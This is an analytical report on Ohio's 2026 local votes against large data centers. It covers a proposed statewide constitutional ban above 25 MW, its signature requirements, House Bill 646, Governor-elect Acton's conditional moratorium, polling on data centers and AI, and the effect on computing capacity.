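The signatures are due 125 days before the election, so the deadline for November 2027 is June 30. That was a little less than seven months away in early December. The table shows how many signatures a month the campaign would need from then on, starting from the 130,000 it had in November:

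| Votes cast for governor | Valid signatures needed | Monthly pace if 80% are valid | Monthly pace if 72% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 million | 443,000 | 62,000 | 71,000 |
| 4.75 million | 475,000 | 68,000 | 77,000 |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 73,000 | 82,000 |

From April to November the campaign averaged about 18,000 signatures a month. At that rate, it would have only about 250,000 at the end of June, before the boards rejected any.

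The monthly rate fell sharply after June. Between late May and late June, the total grew at a rate of nearly 50,000 signatures a month, though some of that was probably a backlog of uncounted signatures. From late June to November, it grew by only about 10,000 a month. The July deadline had passed, and some of the people who might have carried the statewide petition were working on local ones. Those local campaigns are now over, so the volunteers and their contacts in towns like Trenton and Upper Sandusky are available again.

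In the petition's first eight days, each volunteer collected about 55 signatures a day. At that rate, the campaign would need roughly 37 to 49 people collecting signatures every day until the end of June. This is possible for a statewide group, but the first signatures are usually the easiest to get, especially where residents are already fighting a project. Someone also has to witness each signature, so the campaign can't collect them online.

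The county requirement should be less of a problem. In a county where 10,000 people voted for governor, 500 valid signatures are enough, and the campaign is strongest in rural areas. It has been weaker in Columbus. Franklin County has about 11 percent of Ohio's population but supplied only about 5,000 of the campaign's first 83,742 signatures, or 6 percent. The campaign will have difficulty reaching the statewide total without many more signatures from the large cities.

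### Do the old signatures still count?

Ohio doesn't limit how long a petition for a constitutional amendment can circulate, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*. Signatures from April 2026 can therefore count toward the 2027 ballot, as long as the campaign keeps the same text. Signatures on the preliminary petition from March don't count, because the main petition has to include the attorney general's certification.

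Older signatures lose some of their value. State law requires signers to be qualified voters on the day the campaign files the petition, not on the day they signed. Some will have moved or died by then, and others will forget that they signed and sign again.

If the secretary of state finds too few valid signatures, the campaign gets ten more days to collect the rest. That could be enough time to make up a shortfall of a few thousand signatures, but not one of 100,000.

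Missing the 2027 ballot wouldn't end the campaign. Ohio won't elect another governor until 2030, so the signature requirement will stay the same for the 2028 and 2029 ballots. To meet the July 5, 2028 deadline for that November's ballot, the campaign would need 22,000 to 30,000 signatures a month, which is not far above its average. That makes 2028 a much more realistic goal for volunteers than 2027, which would probably require paid signature gatherers or a big increase in volunteers.

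Passing the amendment would take a simple majority of those voting on it. In August 2023, Ohio voters rejected a proposal to raise the threshold to 60 percent. The October poll in which 71 percent favored a temporary ban is encouraging for Conserve Ohio, but respondents hadn't yet seen a statewide advertising campaign against a permanent ban.

### The case for putting a ban in the constitution

Baurichter's main argument is that "people need to have a direct voice in their government and their future," as he told Jarrell (2026) in *Proposed constitutional amendment seeks to ban data center construction in Ohio*. An amendment would let the public decide without the cooperation of officials who have signed confidentiality agreements.

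The statewide amendment would also stop developers from getting around a local ban by building a few miles away, as Amazon still could outside Trenton, and leaving the same neighbors with the noise and traffic. Towns would no longer have to compete for large data centers by offering tax abatements.

The organizers could instead propose an ordinary law by petition, which requires fewer signatures. But the legislature could repeal or weaken the law, whereas only another statewide vote could change a constitutional amendment.

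Supporters also worry about how much more the industry will build. Erin Derzon, a volunteer in northeast Ohio, told the Geauga County Maple Leaf that southern Ohio was starting to look like the dense row of data centers in Virginia. Each project may look tolerable on its own, and a local council has little reason to consider the combined effect of many projects on the grid or farmland.

### The case against it

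The amendment's permanence attracts supporters, but it is also its biggest weakness. Because the 25 MW limit would be in the constitution, Ohio would need another statewide election to change it if it turned out to be too low, or if new cooling and power systems removed most of the harm. The limit is also based only on electricity use, so it would ban a quiet 30 MW data center on an old industrial site but could still allow a noisy 24 MW one beside a neighborhood.

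The amendment would also take the decision away from communities that want data centers. New Albany has built much of its budget around them, and its residents would lose future projects because voters elsewhere objected. This is awkward for a campaign that grew out of complaints about communities not being heard. The campaign's best reply is that data centers impose costs beyond the towns that host them, particularly through transmission lines. But that supports charging data centers for those costs at least as well as banning them.

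A ban wouldn't necessarily protect Ohioans from higher electricity bills either, because projects that moved to Pennsylvania would still affect prices in the same PJM auctions.

Construction unions would probably oppose the amendment to protect jobs. Bobby Angst of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers Local 648 told the Journal-News that data centers were bringing back demand for electricians and that he had pages of applicants for the work. DeMora also opposes a ban because of jobs. WOUB expects business groups to oppose the amendment too. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has already argued in *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) that Ohio "should not slam the door" on investment.

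Sean O'Leary, a researcher at the Ohio River Valley Institute, doubts that the investment does much for the places that receive it. He told the *Journal-News* that eastern Ohio's natural gas boom brought more than $110 billion to eight counties with a combined population of 300,000. Those counties then had the worst job and population losses in the state.

O'Leary's comparison shows that a large investment can leave a local economy weak when it employs few people. It doesn't show that the investment caused the decline, since the counties might have lost even more jobs without it. Data centers differ from gas wells because a town can negotiate annual payments from them, as New Albany and Sidney did. The comparison gives towns good reason to be skeptical of promised jobs, but it is a weaker reason for a statewide ban that would prevent them from negotiating these payments.

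### Would the ban survive in federal court?

The amendment would still have to comply with federal law, but most of it would probably survive a challenge because states have broad power over land use. The US Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states, but courts mainly strike down laws that favor local companies over outsiders. The 25 MW limit would apply equally to Ohio and out-of-state developers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on certain pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

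Existing tax agreements could cause more trouble. Amazon, Meta and Google have contracts that exempt their Ohio data centers from sales tax for up to 40 years. In *Dodge v. Woolsey*, a case from the 1850s, the US Supreme Court held that Ohio couldn't use its new constitution to escape a tax deal it had made with a bank. The companies could cite that case if the amendment interfered with their contracts. Ohio could answer that it had promised a tax exemption on whatever they built but had never promised to let them keep building.

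The ban could also conflict with federal control of federal property. In 2025, the US Department of Energy included its former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, in southern Ohio, on a list of 16 sites it was considering for AI data centers. Ohio can't stop the federal government from building on its own land. It is harder to predict whether the ban would apply to a private company that leased the land. That would depend partly on the terms Congress had set for the land's use.

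Congress could also pass a law that prevents states from banning data centers. Federal law overrides state constitutions, so the amendment would protect a ban from state lawmakers but not from Congress.

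## What could the legislature and the new governor do instead?

State lawmakers could address many of the complaints behind the November votes without banning data centers. House Bill 646 would charge large data centers for the electricity costs they directly cause and halve the tax breaks for new ones. It stalled in June 2026 and still hadn't passed by late November. Bills that don't pass by the end of December expire, so sponsors would have to start again in January, when Democrat Amy Acton becomes governor. Acton has called for a "conditional moratorium" on new data centers, but she can't impose most of it without the legislature.

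### The joint committee's hearings

House Bill 646 began as a plan to study data centers. The House passed it on March 18, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 646* (2026). Fleeson (2026) explained in *H.B. 646 Bill Analysis* that this version only created a study commission in the state's Department of Development.

Before the Senate acted on it, the Republican chairs of the two energy committees, Representative Adam Holmes and Senator Brian Chavez, set up their own study. They announced the Joint Data Center Committee on May 13, according to the Ohio House's *Holmes, Chavez Announce Joint Data Center Committee* (2026). Downs (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Committee to Study Ohio Data Centers* that the committee had six Republicans and two Democrats and planned to start meeting on May 27.

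Ohio's joint data center committee heard 20 hours of testimony but doesn't appear to have published written findings. *Ohio's Joint Data Center Committee Holds 20 Hours of Testimony* (Fortney, 2026) directs readers to a video of highlights that supposedly "dispelled the rumors." It was written for the state Senate's website, so it is closer to publicity than to a finding.

The co-chairs told reporters more. Chavez said the companies were "absolutely willing to pay for everything that they use" but had left lawmakers to work out how to divide the costs, which he called "a very difficult calculus," according to News From The States. Holmes said the question was "cost causation," meaning which customers cause which costs.

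On June 9, less than two weeks after the hearings were due to begin, Chavez said the committee "has done its job," according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers unveil data center regulations*. That day the Senate Energy Committee took up a rewritten House Bill 646, which replaced the study commission with nearly 50 pages of regulations.

### What House Bill 646 would do

The Ohio General Assembly's *Sub. H. B. No. 646*, the version the Senate committee approved, applies its main electricity and water rules to data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. The proposed constitutional amendment would ban data centers above the same threshold.

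The bill would make data center operators alone pay all the "direct costs" of supplying them with electricity, including power plants, transmission and local wires. Any utility without a special tariff for data centers would have 60 days to propose one. This would help customers of AES Ohio, whom AEP Ohio's tariff doesn't protect. But the bill would allow, not require, a tariff to set minimum payments, collateral and exit fees, so state regulators would decide how strict to be.

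The word "direct" also leaves a gap, because a data center's owner could argue that the higher capacity prices the data center causes for households aren't a direct cost of serving it.

A second rule partly addresses that problem. New data centers above 250 MW would have to offset the power they take from the grid by building a power plant, signing a contract with one, or using a similar arrangement. A new plant adds to the region's supply, which helps hold down capacity prices, but a contract with an existing plant would also satisfy the rule without adding any supply. The rule would probably also encourage more on-site gas plants, like the one planned in Ashville.

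Data centers that already have a utility contract would be exempt from these electricity rules unless they expanded substantially. AEP Ohio alone has many such contracts, most of them older than its tariff.

The water rules are weaker. Owners would have to follow "best industry practices" for saving water, report their daily use to the state once a year, and monitor their wastewater. The bill does not limit how much water a data center may use, so a village with a few wells would get better information but no guarantee that its supply would last.

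The bill would also do little about secrecy. It would prohibit using non-disclosure agreements to block the release of public records, but Chavez acknowledged that such agreements are already "subject to the current law," Donaldson (2026) reported in *Ohio lawmakers introduce, may advance data center bill within 48 hours*. Mount Orab's council members could have signed the same agreements under the bill.

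It contains no zoning rules, so it would leave the November bans in place.

### Which tax breaks would it cut?

The bill would reduce new sales-tax breaks from 100 percent to 50 percent and limit local tax abatements to 50 percent. The VW Independent reported the sales-tax change, while Donaldson (2026), in *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers*, mentioned the abatement limit.

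A company buying $1 billion of equipment under a new agreement would owe at least $28.75 million in state sales tax, compared with nothing under a full exemption. A data center above 250 MW would also have to meet the power-supply rule to qualify for any exemption.

A community could exempt from local property tax no more than half of the value a data center adds to a site. Trenton gave Prologis a 75 percent exemption. At 50 percent, the city and its schools would collect roughly $2.5 million a year instead of $1.3 million, assuming Prologis still came.

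Companies receiving a local tax break would also have to post a bond or cash, similar to the guarantee that Perry's voters approved in November. WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* reported that the tax commissioner would hold this security, but the bill assigns that role to the local government. The minimum amount is the data center's projected salaries over its first ten years. A data center like Trenton's would need up to $90 million of security if it had its full $9 million payroll from the start. Oddly, a company that promises fewer jobs could post a smaller bond.

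Under the June 9 draft, companies could keep a sales-tax exemption of up to 75 percent if they built on brownfields, which are former industrial sites, or arranged their own power, according to Donaldson. The version the committee approved has no such incentive. House Speaker Matt Huffman still said in November that the bill "incentivizes brownfields," so he may have been thinking of the earlier draft.

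Neither cut to the tax break would apply to existing agreements. Amazon, Meta and Google would keep their sales-tax exemptions until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively. Senator Kent Smith, a Democrat, told reporters that these deals leave "76% of the market" unaffected. The Vindicator reported that other companies' projects would also keep the full break if the state had already approved them, even if construction hadn't begun.

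The savings would therefore be small for years. If companies other than those three received 24 percent of the $1.57 billion exemption in 2025, halving their share would have saved the state about $190 million, or less if any of them had an existing agreement.

### Why the bill failed in June

Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, had already frozen new sales-tax exemptions, so a new project could get none. The bill could therefore have restored half of the tax break, even though it looked like a cut from 100 percent to 50. House members' objections to extending the break ended the negotiations, according to WYSU's *DeWine*. Tomich (2026) also reported in *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers* that lawmakers couldn't agree on how large the incentives should be.

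Donaldson (2026) reported in *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* that the effort stalled late on June 10. The Senate had "informally passed" the bill, meaning that senators postponed the vote and left the bill on their calendar. They could still pass it in December. The House would then have to vote again, because it has approved only the study commission.

WYSU says DeWine's freeze began in May, but Downs (2026), in *Agreement on Data Centers Falters as Ohio Lawmakers Go on Recess*, says he announced it on June 2. May is more likely, since Donaldson also wrote in November that the freeze took effect a month before the bill died. In August, DeWine said the freeze would "continue until I leave office" and that the next governor should decide what to do.

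The freeze works because state law says only that the Ohio Tax Credit Authority "may" grant the exemption. But the freeze doesn't affect Amazon, Meta or Google, because their agreements already cover their future data centers.

With the legislature away for the summer, Ohio House Democrats wrote to DeWine in July asking for executive action on electricity costs. They argued that a bill would take effect too late to protect customers that fall. In August, state regulators acted without a new law when they issued an order on default power for AEP Ohio's large data centers.

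### What lawmakers have done since the election

Republican leaders did not commit to a plan in November, and neither Huffman nor Senate President Rob McColley promised a vote. Huffman called House Bill 646 "a good bill" that might need "some other fine tuning." McColley said that everything lawmakers had discussed before was "up for discussion now," according to The VW Independent.

The Democratic leaders in the legislature wanted action on data centers. Nickie Antonio, who leads the party in the Senate, said all legislators should look at what voters had told them in the local elections. Her House counterpart, Dani Isaacsohn, said Acton should set the direction but that the legislature could and should act too.

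The only reported progress was on a different bill, Senate Bill 374, which had its first committee hearing on November 17. Sponsored by Smith and Republican Bill Blessing, it would end new sales-tax exemptions for data centers starting October 1, 2027. Until then, only the freeze would prevent new exemptions, and only if Acton kept it in place. Smith also wants to recover tax breaks companies have already received, which would probably lead to a court fight over their contracts.

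Blessing told Donaldson that if the debate stalled again, it might be because of lobbying by a "very formidable" coalition of business and labor. Construction unions want the jobs, which makes it harder for Democrats to oppose the industry.

Conserve Ohio wants the legislature to stop new data centers for 12 months. If the pause began in spring 2027, it would last past the November election, when the group hopes to have its amendment on the ballot, so developers couldn't rush to start building before a ban took effect. It would also help towns whose moratoriums expire early in 2027. But House Bill 646 doesn't include a pause, and Republicans dismissed the idea of a halt when Acton raised it in September, according to *Acton suggesting data center halt along with gas tax holiday* (Kasler, 2026).

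### Bills that would weaken regulation

Policy Matters Ohio supports passing House Bill 646 as a "step in the right direction" but considers it inadequate. The day after the election, it also warned lawmakers not to undermine new regulations with other bills. *Voters want data center regulation* (Stein, 2026) identifies those bills as House Bills 11, 775 and 1024.

Policy Matters warns that the bills would make it harder for Acton's administration to carry out regulations and could give legislative leaders what amounts to a veto over state agencies' decisions. This matters for House Bill 646 because that bill leaves many details to agencies. For example, the Ohio EPA would decide how data centers must test their wastewater.

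House Bill 392 is a greater threat to local governments. The pending bill would restrict local zoning of data centers and could put the November bans at risk.

If any of the four bills passed in December, DeWine would decide whether to sign it. From January, Acton could veto any that passed, and the legislature would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber to override her.

### Acton's conditional moratorium

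Acton announced her plan on July 27, according to WYSU's *Democrat running for Ohio governor calls for conditional moratorium* (2026). Her main conditions are that data centers:

- pay 100 percent of their utility costs;
- use only union labor for construction;
- meet Ohio's environmental standards;
- are open about their plans;
- sign community benefit agreements, which are contracts promising specific benefits to the people nearby;
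- build on brownfields instead of farmland.

Signal Ohio interprets Acton's plan as banning new data centers by default and permitting those that meet its conditions. Republican lawmakers would instead allow data centers by default and regulate them. If Signal Ohio is right, Acton's plan is more a set of entry requirements than a pause, because a company that met them could build immediately.

Her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, also wanted conditions. He said data centers should provide free electricity to families living near them, pay full property taxes and meet strict air and water standards (Skolnick, 2026, *Ramaswamy, Acton take stances on data centers*). *All candidates for Ohio governor have this in common* (Trau, 2026) reported that every candidate proposed some form of moratorium on data centers that didn't meet certain guidelines. The idea that data centers should cover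 their own electricity costs therefore has support in both parties, but the union-labor condition is more likely to divide them.

Acton can't impose most of this alone. Ohio has no state license for data centers that a governor could withhold. An executive order can direct state agencies, but it can't make a city refuse a zoning certificate. Federal law is also an obstacle to the union-labor condition. In a 1993 case about the cleanup of Boston Harbor, the US Supreme Court let a state agency require a union agreement on a project the agency was funding. Requiring one on private construction would be much harder to defend.

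Acton has some power over the sales-tax exemption. The Tax Credit Authority has five members and needs three votes to approve anything. The governor's development director chairs it and the governor appoints two other members, but those two serve four-year terms, so DeWine's choices could stay on for a while. If the members cooperated, Acton could continue the freeze or offer exemptions only to companies that met her conditions. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker has similarly halted new exemptions until lawmakers impose tougher standards, according to Fortune (2026). Either approach would have less effect on Amazon, Meta and Google, which don't need new agreements.

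The governor also appoints the five members of the Public Utilities Commission, which sets the terms on which data centers get electricity, as Henry (2026) reported in *Candidates highlight data center plans. Next Ohio governor will select regulators*. Commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, so Acton might not appoint a majority until 2029, and the Senate must confirm her choices.

Acton could influence on-site gas plants sooner. The Ohio Power Siting Board licenses those plants, and the heads of five state departments, including the Ohio EPA, hold most of its votes. She will choose all five. They would still have to follow the law, and developers could appeal a refusal in court. A data center that already had local zoning and a grid connection might need little from the state beyond an air permit for its generators.

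### What each option would fix

| Option | What it would help with | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Statewide ban above 25 MW | Large new campuses, their gas plants and their use of farmland | Smaller sites that are noisy or use a lot of water; higher capacity prices caused by data centers in other states |
| 12-month pause | A rush to build before the 2027 vote; towns that need time to write rules | Everything else, once the pause ends |
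| Electricity rate rules | The cost of lines and equipment built for data centers | Noise, water, farmland and much of the effect on capacity prices |
| Tax reform | Revenue lost on future projects | Tax breaks under existing agreements; effects on neighbors |
| Local control | Location, noise and distance from houses | Shared electricity costs; projects just outside a town's borders |

Of these options, only a ban would reliably stop a large project that a town wants but its neighbors don't. Rate rules are better suited to addressing electricity bills, because they would also apply to new data centers in places that welcome them. They would work well alongside local control, since towns can set limits on noise and distance but can't control utility rates.

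Tax reform would save money but might not prevent many projects. An estimate by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's own consultants implies that most of the investment would come even without the sales-tax exemption.

House Bill 646 failed because of a dispute over the sales-tax exemption, so lawmakers could remove that part and pass the rules on electricity, water and local taxes. The freeze would continue at least until January, and they could settle the exemption later with Acton. The industry would have less reason to support a bill that didn't restore any of its tax break, but its representatives have already told lawmakers it is willing to pay for the power it uses.

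## Were these votes against AI, and do they slow its build-out?

Ohioans voted mainly against large data centers, not against AI, though dislike of AI probably added some votes. So far the votes have done little to slow the growth of AI computing. The three projects that stopped or stalled in November total perhaps 500 to 1,250 MW, while AEP Ohio alone has nearly 18,000 MW of data centers under contract.

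### What people dislike about data centers

Ohio Northern University's *Ohioans Strongly Oppose Data Center Expansion and Tax Breaks* (2026) reports a poll of 1,650 Ohio adults that the university ran with SurveyUSA from October 8 to 14. Fifty-five percent opposed building data centers in Ohio, and 22 percent supported it. Fifty-seven percent said they would vote for a constitutional amendment to ban new data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW, 22 percent said they would vote against it, and the rest were undecided. Among those polled, the amendment would have passed even if every undecided respondent had voted no, but the poll covered all adults, not just voters.

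Most respondents had practical worries. Seventy-nine percent expected data centers to raise local water and electricity costs, and 66 percent thought they were bad for the environment. The university published a figure by party for only one question, which asked about tax breaks for data centers. Fifty-three percent of strong Republicans opposed the tax breaks, compared with 65 percent of all respondents.

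A year earlier, Ohio Northern University (2025) asked half of its respondents about "data centers" and the other half about "AI centers." It found that 36 percent supported building data centers and 26 percent opposed it, while 31 percent supported building AI centers and 37 percent opposed it. Changing only the label lowered net support by 16 points, which is good evidence that AI itself puts some people off.

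But the fall in net support for data centers over the following year was much larger, from plus 10 in October 2025 to minus 33 in October 2026. National polling suggests that people learning that AI runs in data centers wasn't the main reason, though it may have turned some against them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compared a survey from February and March with one from June and July. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42 to 39 percent. If a growing dislike of AI had caused the rise in opposition, both numbers should have gone up.

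The same survey found that people who used AI often were much less gloomy about it than people who never used it. Yet 60 percent of frequent users opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers.

Gallup (2026) asked the question that most closely ties data centers to AI, which was whether people favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Opposition was 71 percent overall, 75 percent among Democrats, 74 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans. The parties differed more in intensity, with 56 percent of Democrats strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans.

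Polls have produced very different levels of opposition depending on how they describe a data center. Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that data centers power "high-speed internet" for uses such as remote work, telehealth and streaming, and didn't mention AI. Forty-nine percent then favored a data center in their community.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Opposed |
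|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 US adults | A local data center to support AI | 71% |
| Napolitan News Service | May 5–6 | 1,000 registered voters | A local facility that powers the internet | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 US adult citizens | New data centers in the area | 61% |
| Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026) | September 1–10 | 1,000 likely Ohio voters | Data centers in the local community | 75% |
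| Ohio Northern University | October 8–14 | 1,650 Ohio adults | Data centers in Ohio | 55% |

These questions differ in more than the word "AI." Gallup offered no neutral option, whereas a quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose one. That helps explain why Gallup found 71 percent opposed in March and Annenberg found 49 percent at about the same time. Napolitan's description listed only uses that people like, so its result probably understates opposition.

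The most direct evidence on motives comes from an open-ended question that Gallup asked in April. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Concerns about AI made up most of the remaining answers, but few opponents raised them, even though they could give any reason.

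Gallup's description of the public's attitude as "not in my backyard" only partly fits Ohio. Bowling Green State University found that 75 percent of likely voters opposed data centers in their own community, 63 percent opposed them in Ohio, and 55 percent opposed them anywhere in the United States. So about 20 percent of voters might accept a data center outside their own community. In Pennsylvania, six in ten likely voters said the country shouldn't build data centers for AI, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). But voters can oppose data centers everywhere without opposing AI. Someone worried about electricity bills, for example, has good reason to object to a data center hundreds of miles away on the same grid.

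AI is also unpopular, though less so than data centers. In Oregon, DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) found that 71 percent of people had a negative impression of data centers and 61 percent had one of AI. King and Gavazzi (2026), two Ohio State professors, surveyed 501 Ohioans and concluded in *Ohioans don't want AI to control us* that people want to use AI but also want the government to regulate it.

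### What the organizers object to

Angela Huffman, who helped organize the Upper Sandusky ban, told the *Ohio Capital Journal* that she doesn't oppose AI or development in general. She objects to tax abatements, the lack of local protections, and how the industry operates, which she called "predatory." She said in the story The VW Independent carried that with a level playing field from the start, "I don't think there would have been ..."

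Conserve Ohio's statement after the election was angrier, but the group directed it at elected officials, whom it accused of "self-dealing, corporate fealty, and greed." Some of its organizers mention AI, as Danielle Kinhalt did when describing the statewide amendment's target. But the campaign's leaders have argued mostly about bills, water, farmland and secrecy, and their 25 MW limit applies equally to sites that stream films and sites that train AI models.

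### The votes outside Ohio

Ohio had just over half of the country's data center measures on November 3. Ballotpedia counted 41 measures in ten states, and the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The VW Independent gave a total of 47, citing Redbud Consulting's tracker. The totals are consistent because voters had decided six other measures earlier in the year, all against data centers.

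On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that is already under construction (Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Ballotpedia counts this as two measures, which brings the 2026 total to 49, with 46 against data centers and three in favor. Two more votes are due this month. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on a ban that starts at 25 MW, the same threshold the Ohio campaign uses (McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

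Nine of the 40 losses on November 3 were on non-binding questions, so data centers now face fewer legal barriers than the total suggests. The votes also took place where opponents were already organized. Duane Morris Government Strategies (2026), a lobbying firm that tracks the votes, reports that residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by Ballotpedia's September count.

Bonatesta also sorts Ohio's measures more carefully than the election-night stories did. Eleven were bans, eight of them partial. Grove City's measure requires voter approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters rejected another Ohio measure, a non-binding question in support of data centers. By elimination, that was Monroeville's, so Rogelberg's count of 13 bans and heavy restrictions should be 12. It also means that opponents of data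 centers had to vote no on six of the 21 measures.

Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, was the exception on November 3. Its voters rejected a charter amendment by 325 to 105. The amendment would only have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development, though Newsweek's headline described the result as a vote in favor of data centers. It wouldn't have affected the data center that Applied Digital already had permission to build there. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, disputed that it was a referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The residents who proposed it blamed its defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*).

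Clarksville's vote was also indirect, since it concerned how to finance the project, not whether to allow it. Still, voters there could have made things harder for a data center but chose not to.

No state voted on a statewide data center measure in 2026. Besides Ohio, at least four states have adopted or are considering statewide limits, though few are outright bans. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers by the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has promised a pause. A proposed Massachusetts initiative, which couldn't reach the ballot until 2028, would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data center before it could get a permit.

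### Data centers in Ohio's Senate and governor's races

On August 18, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, sent AI companies a memo titled "Ohio Data Center Risk." It described the race between Senator Jon Husted and Sherrod Brown as a "dead heat," called data centers "the new problem," and said Brown was campaigning against them "because it works" (Downs, 2026, *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio’s Elections?*). The committee told the companies that they would have to repair the industry's reputation themselves because campaigns couldn't. The committee had a reason to stress the danger, since it wanted the companies' help, but it also had access to private campaign polling and little to gain from making its own candidate look weak.

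Brown won in November, which is consistent with the memo but doesn't show that data centers decided the race. Bowling Green State University polls put Brown's lead at 3 points in early September and 6 in early October. *Ohio General Election 2026* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,090 likely voters, put it at 2 points in late October. Each of these leads could be due to sampling error, so they can't show whether the attacks on data centers were winning Brown votes.

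Voters also had other reasons to vote for a Democrat. In the university's October poll, likely voters most often named the economy, inflation, government corruption and health care as their main concerns. In the YouGov poll, 49 percent rated the economy "poor" and 54 percent disapproved of President Trump. Brown's party also did well across the country, gaining more than 260 seats in state legislatures.

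The Columbus Focal's *Ohio Voters Reject Data Center Expansion at the Ballot Box* (2026) says that Brown's strategy "resonated" and was worth losing some union support. But a candidate can win despite a strategy. A better test would compare Brown's results in towns that were fighting a data center with those in similar towns that weren't.

The evidence that data centers changed what candidates promised is stronger. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, spent the primary campaign calling for more AI infrastructure in Ohio, according to *Ramaswamy's data center push faces growing Ohio backlash*. In August, he promised to halt approvals of new data centers until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Husted introduced a bill that would make data center companies pay for their own power. Brown also changed his position, and Republicans pointed out that he had supported data centers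 in 2015. Robert Alexander, a political scientist at Bowling Green, said that most politicians had changed their public positions in response to polls.

The election is harder to interpret because no major candidate for governor wanted data centers without conditions. Amy Acton won, and according to Bonatesta, Republicans lost their supermajority in the Ohio House. From January they will need some Democratic votes to override a veto, including a veto of any bill that weakened the local bans.

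### How much computing capacity has Ohio lost?

Three projects stopped or stalled because of the November votes. The only firm figure is for Smartland Energy's gas plant in Upper Sandusky, which would have supplied a data center with up to 150 MW.

The size of the Wilmington project can be estimated from its $6 billion cost. According to Ballotpedia News, a developer has proposed an 800 MW campus in Janesville, Wisconsin, for $8 billion. That is $10 million per megawatt, a typical price for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. AI chips can raise the total to around $40 million per megawatt. Wilmington's $6 billion would pay for about 600 MW without chips or 150 MW with them. The best available guide to the size of Vantage's project in Oregon, Ohio, is the usual range for a hyperscale site.

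| Project | Estimated size | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Sandusky (Smartland) | 150 MW | Size of the planned gas plant |
| Wilmington | 150–600 MW | Cost of $6 billion |
| Oregon (Vantage) | 200–500 MW | Usual size of a hyperscale site |
| Total | 500–1,250 MW | |

The total leaves out the 250 MW data center in Trenton and the Ashville campus with its 800 MW gas plant, because both are going ahead for now. It also leaves out projects in Sunbury, Piqua and Pataskala, where the effect of the bans is still unclear. The biggest uncertainty is a possible 1,300 MW site in Adams County, where voters adopted zoning that could block it. If the site is blocked, the total would at least double.

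The three projects equal about 3 to 7 percent of the 17,861 MW of data centers that AEP Ohio had under contract. Their share of the whole state's pipeline is smaller, because other utilities have contracts too. Some of the contracted data centers may never be built, though.

Nationally, the loss is even smaller. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast in 2024 that US data centers would use 325 to 580 million MWh in 2028, up from 176 million in 2023. That increase equals 17,000 to 46,000 MW of constant use. Even running at full power all year, the three Ohio projects would have made up 1 to 7 percent of it.

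### Canceled, delayed or moved?

A project that leaves one town is a loss to AI only if nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reported in October that public opposition had stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects across the country. At the costs used above, that would be 2,500 to 10,000 MW, enough to matter. But the figure includes projects that are only delayed, and it doesn't subtract any that moved.

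People in the industry describe delays and relocations more than cancellations. In June, John McWilliams, who studies data centers at the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, said local resistance was slowing the market and making some developers rethink their sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* (2026). His firm earns money from property deals, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

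Amazon could still build just outside Trenton's city limits. In August, while volunteers were collecting signatures for local bans, Nvidia announced a $1.5 billion investment in a data center for OpenAI in Pike County, which borders Adams County. SB Energy will build and own the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, Downs reported.

PJM's shortage of electricity capacity also limits how much difference a local ban makes. Because of the shortage, developers in many places are waiting for power rather than land. When one project drops out, the power it would have used can go to the next in line. Total computing then stays about the same, though it may come online later or in a less convenient place.

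This would change if bans covered whole states. A developer can easily avoid Oregon or Wilmington, but the statewide amendment would close all of Ohio to new sites above 25 MW. A company that had planned around central Ohio's power lines and fiber-optic cables would have to start again elsewhere. The Republican committee warned in its memo that if the issue was still this powerful in November, officials elsewhere would use Ohio as their reason to oppose data centers.

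### The industry's pledge

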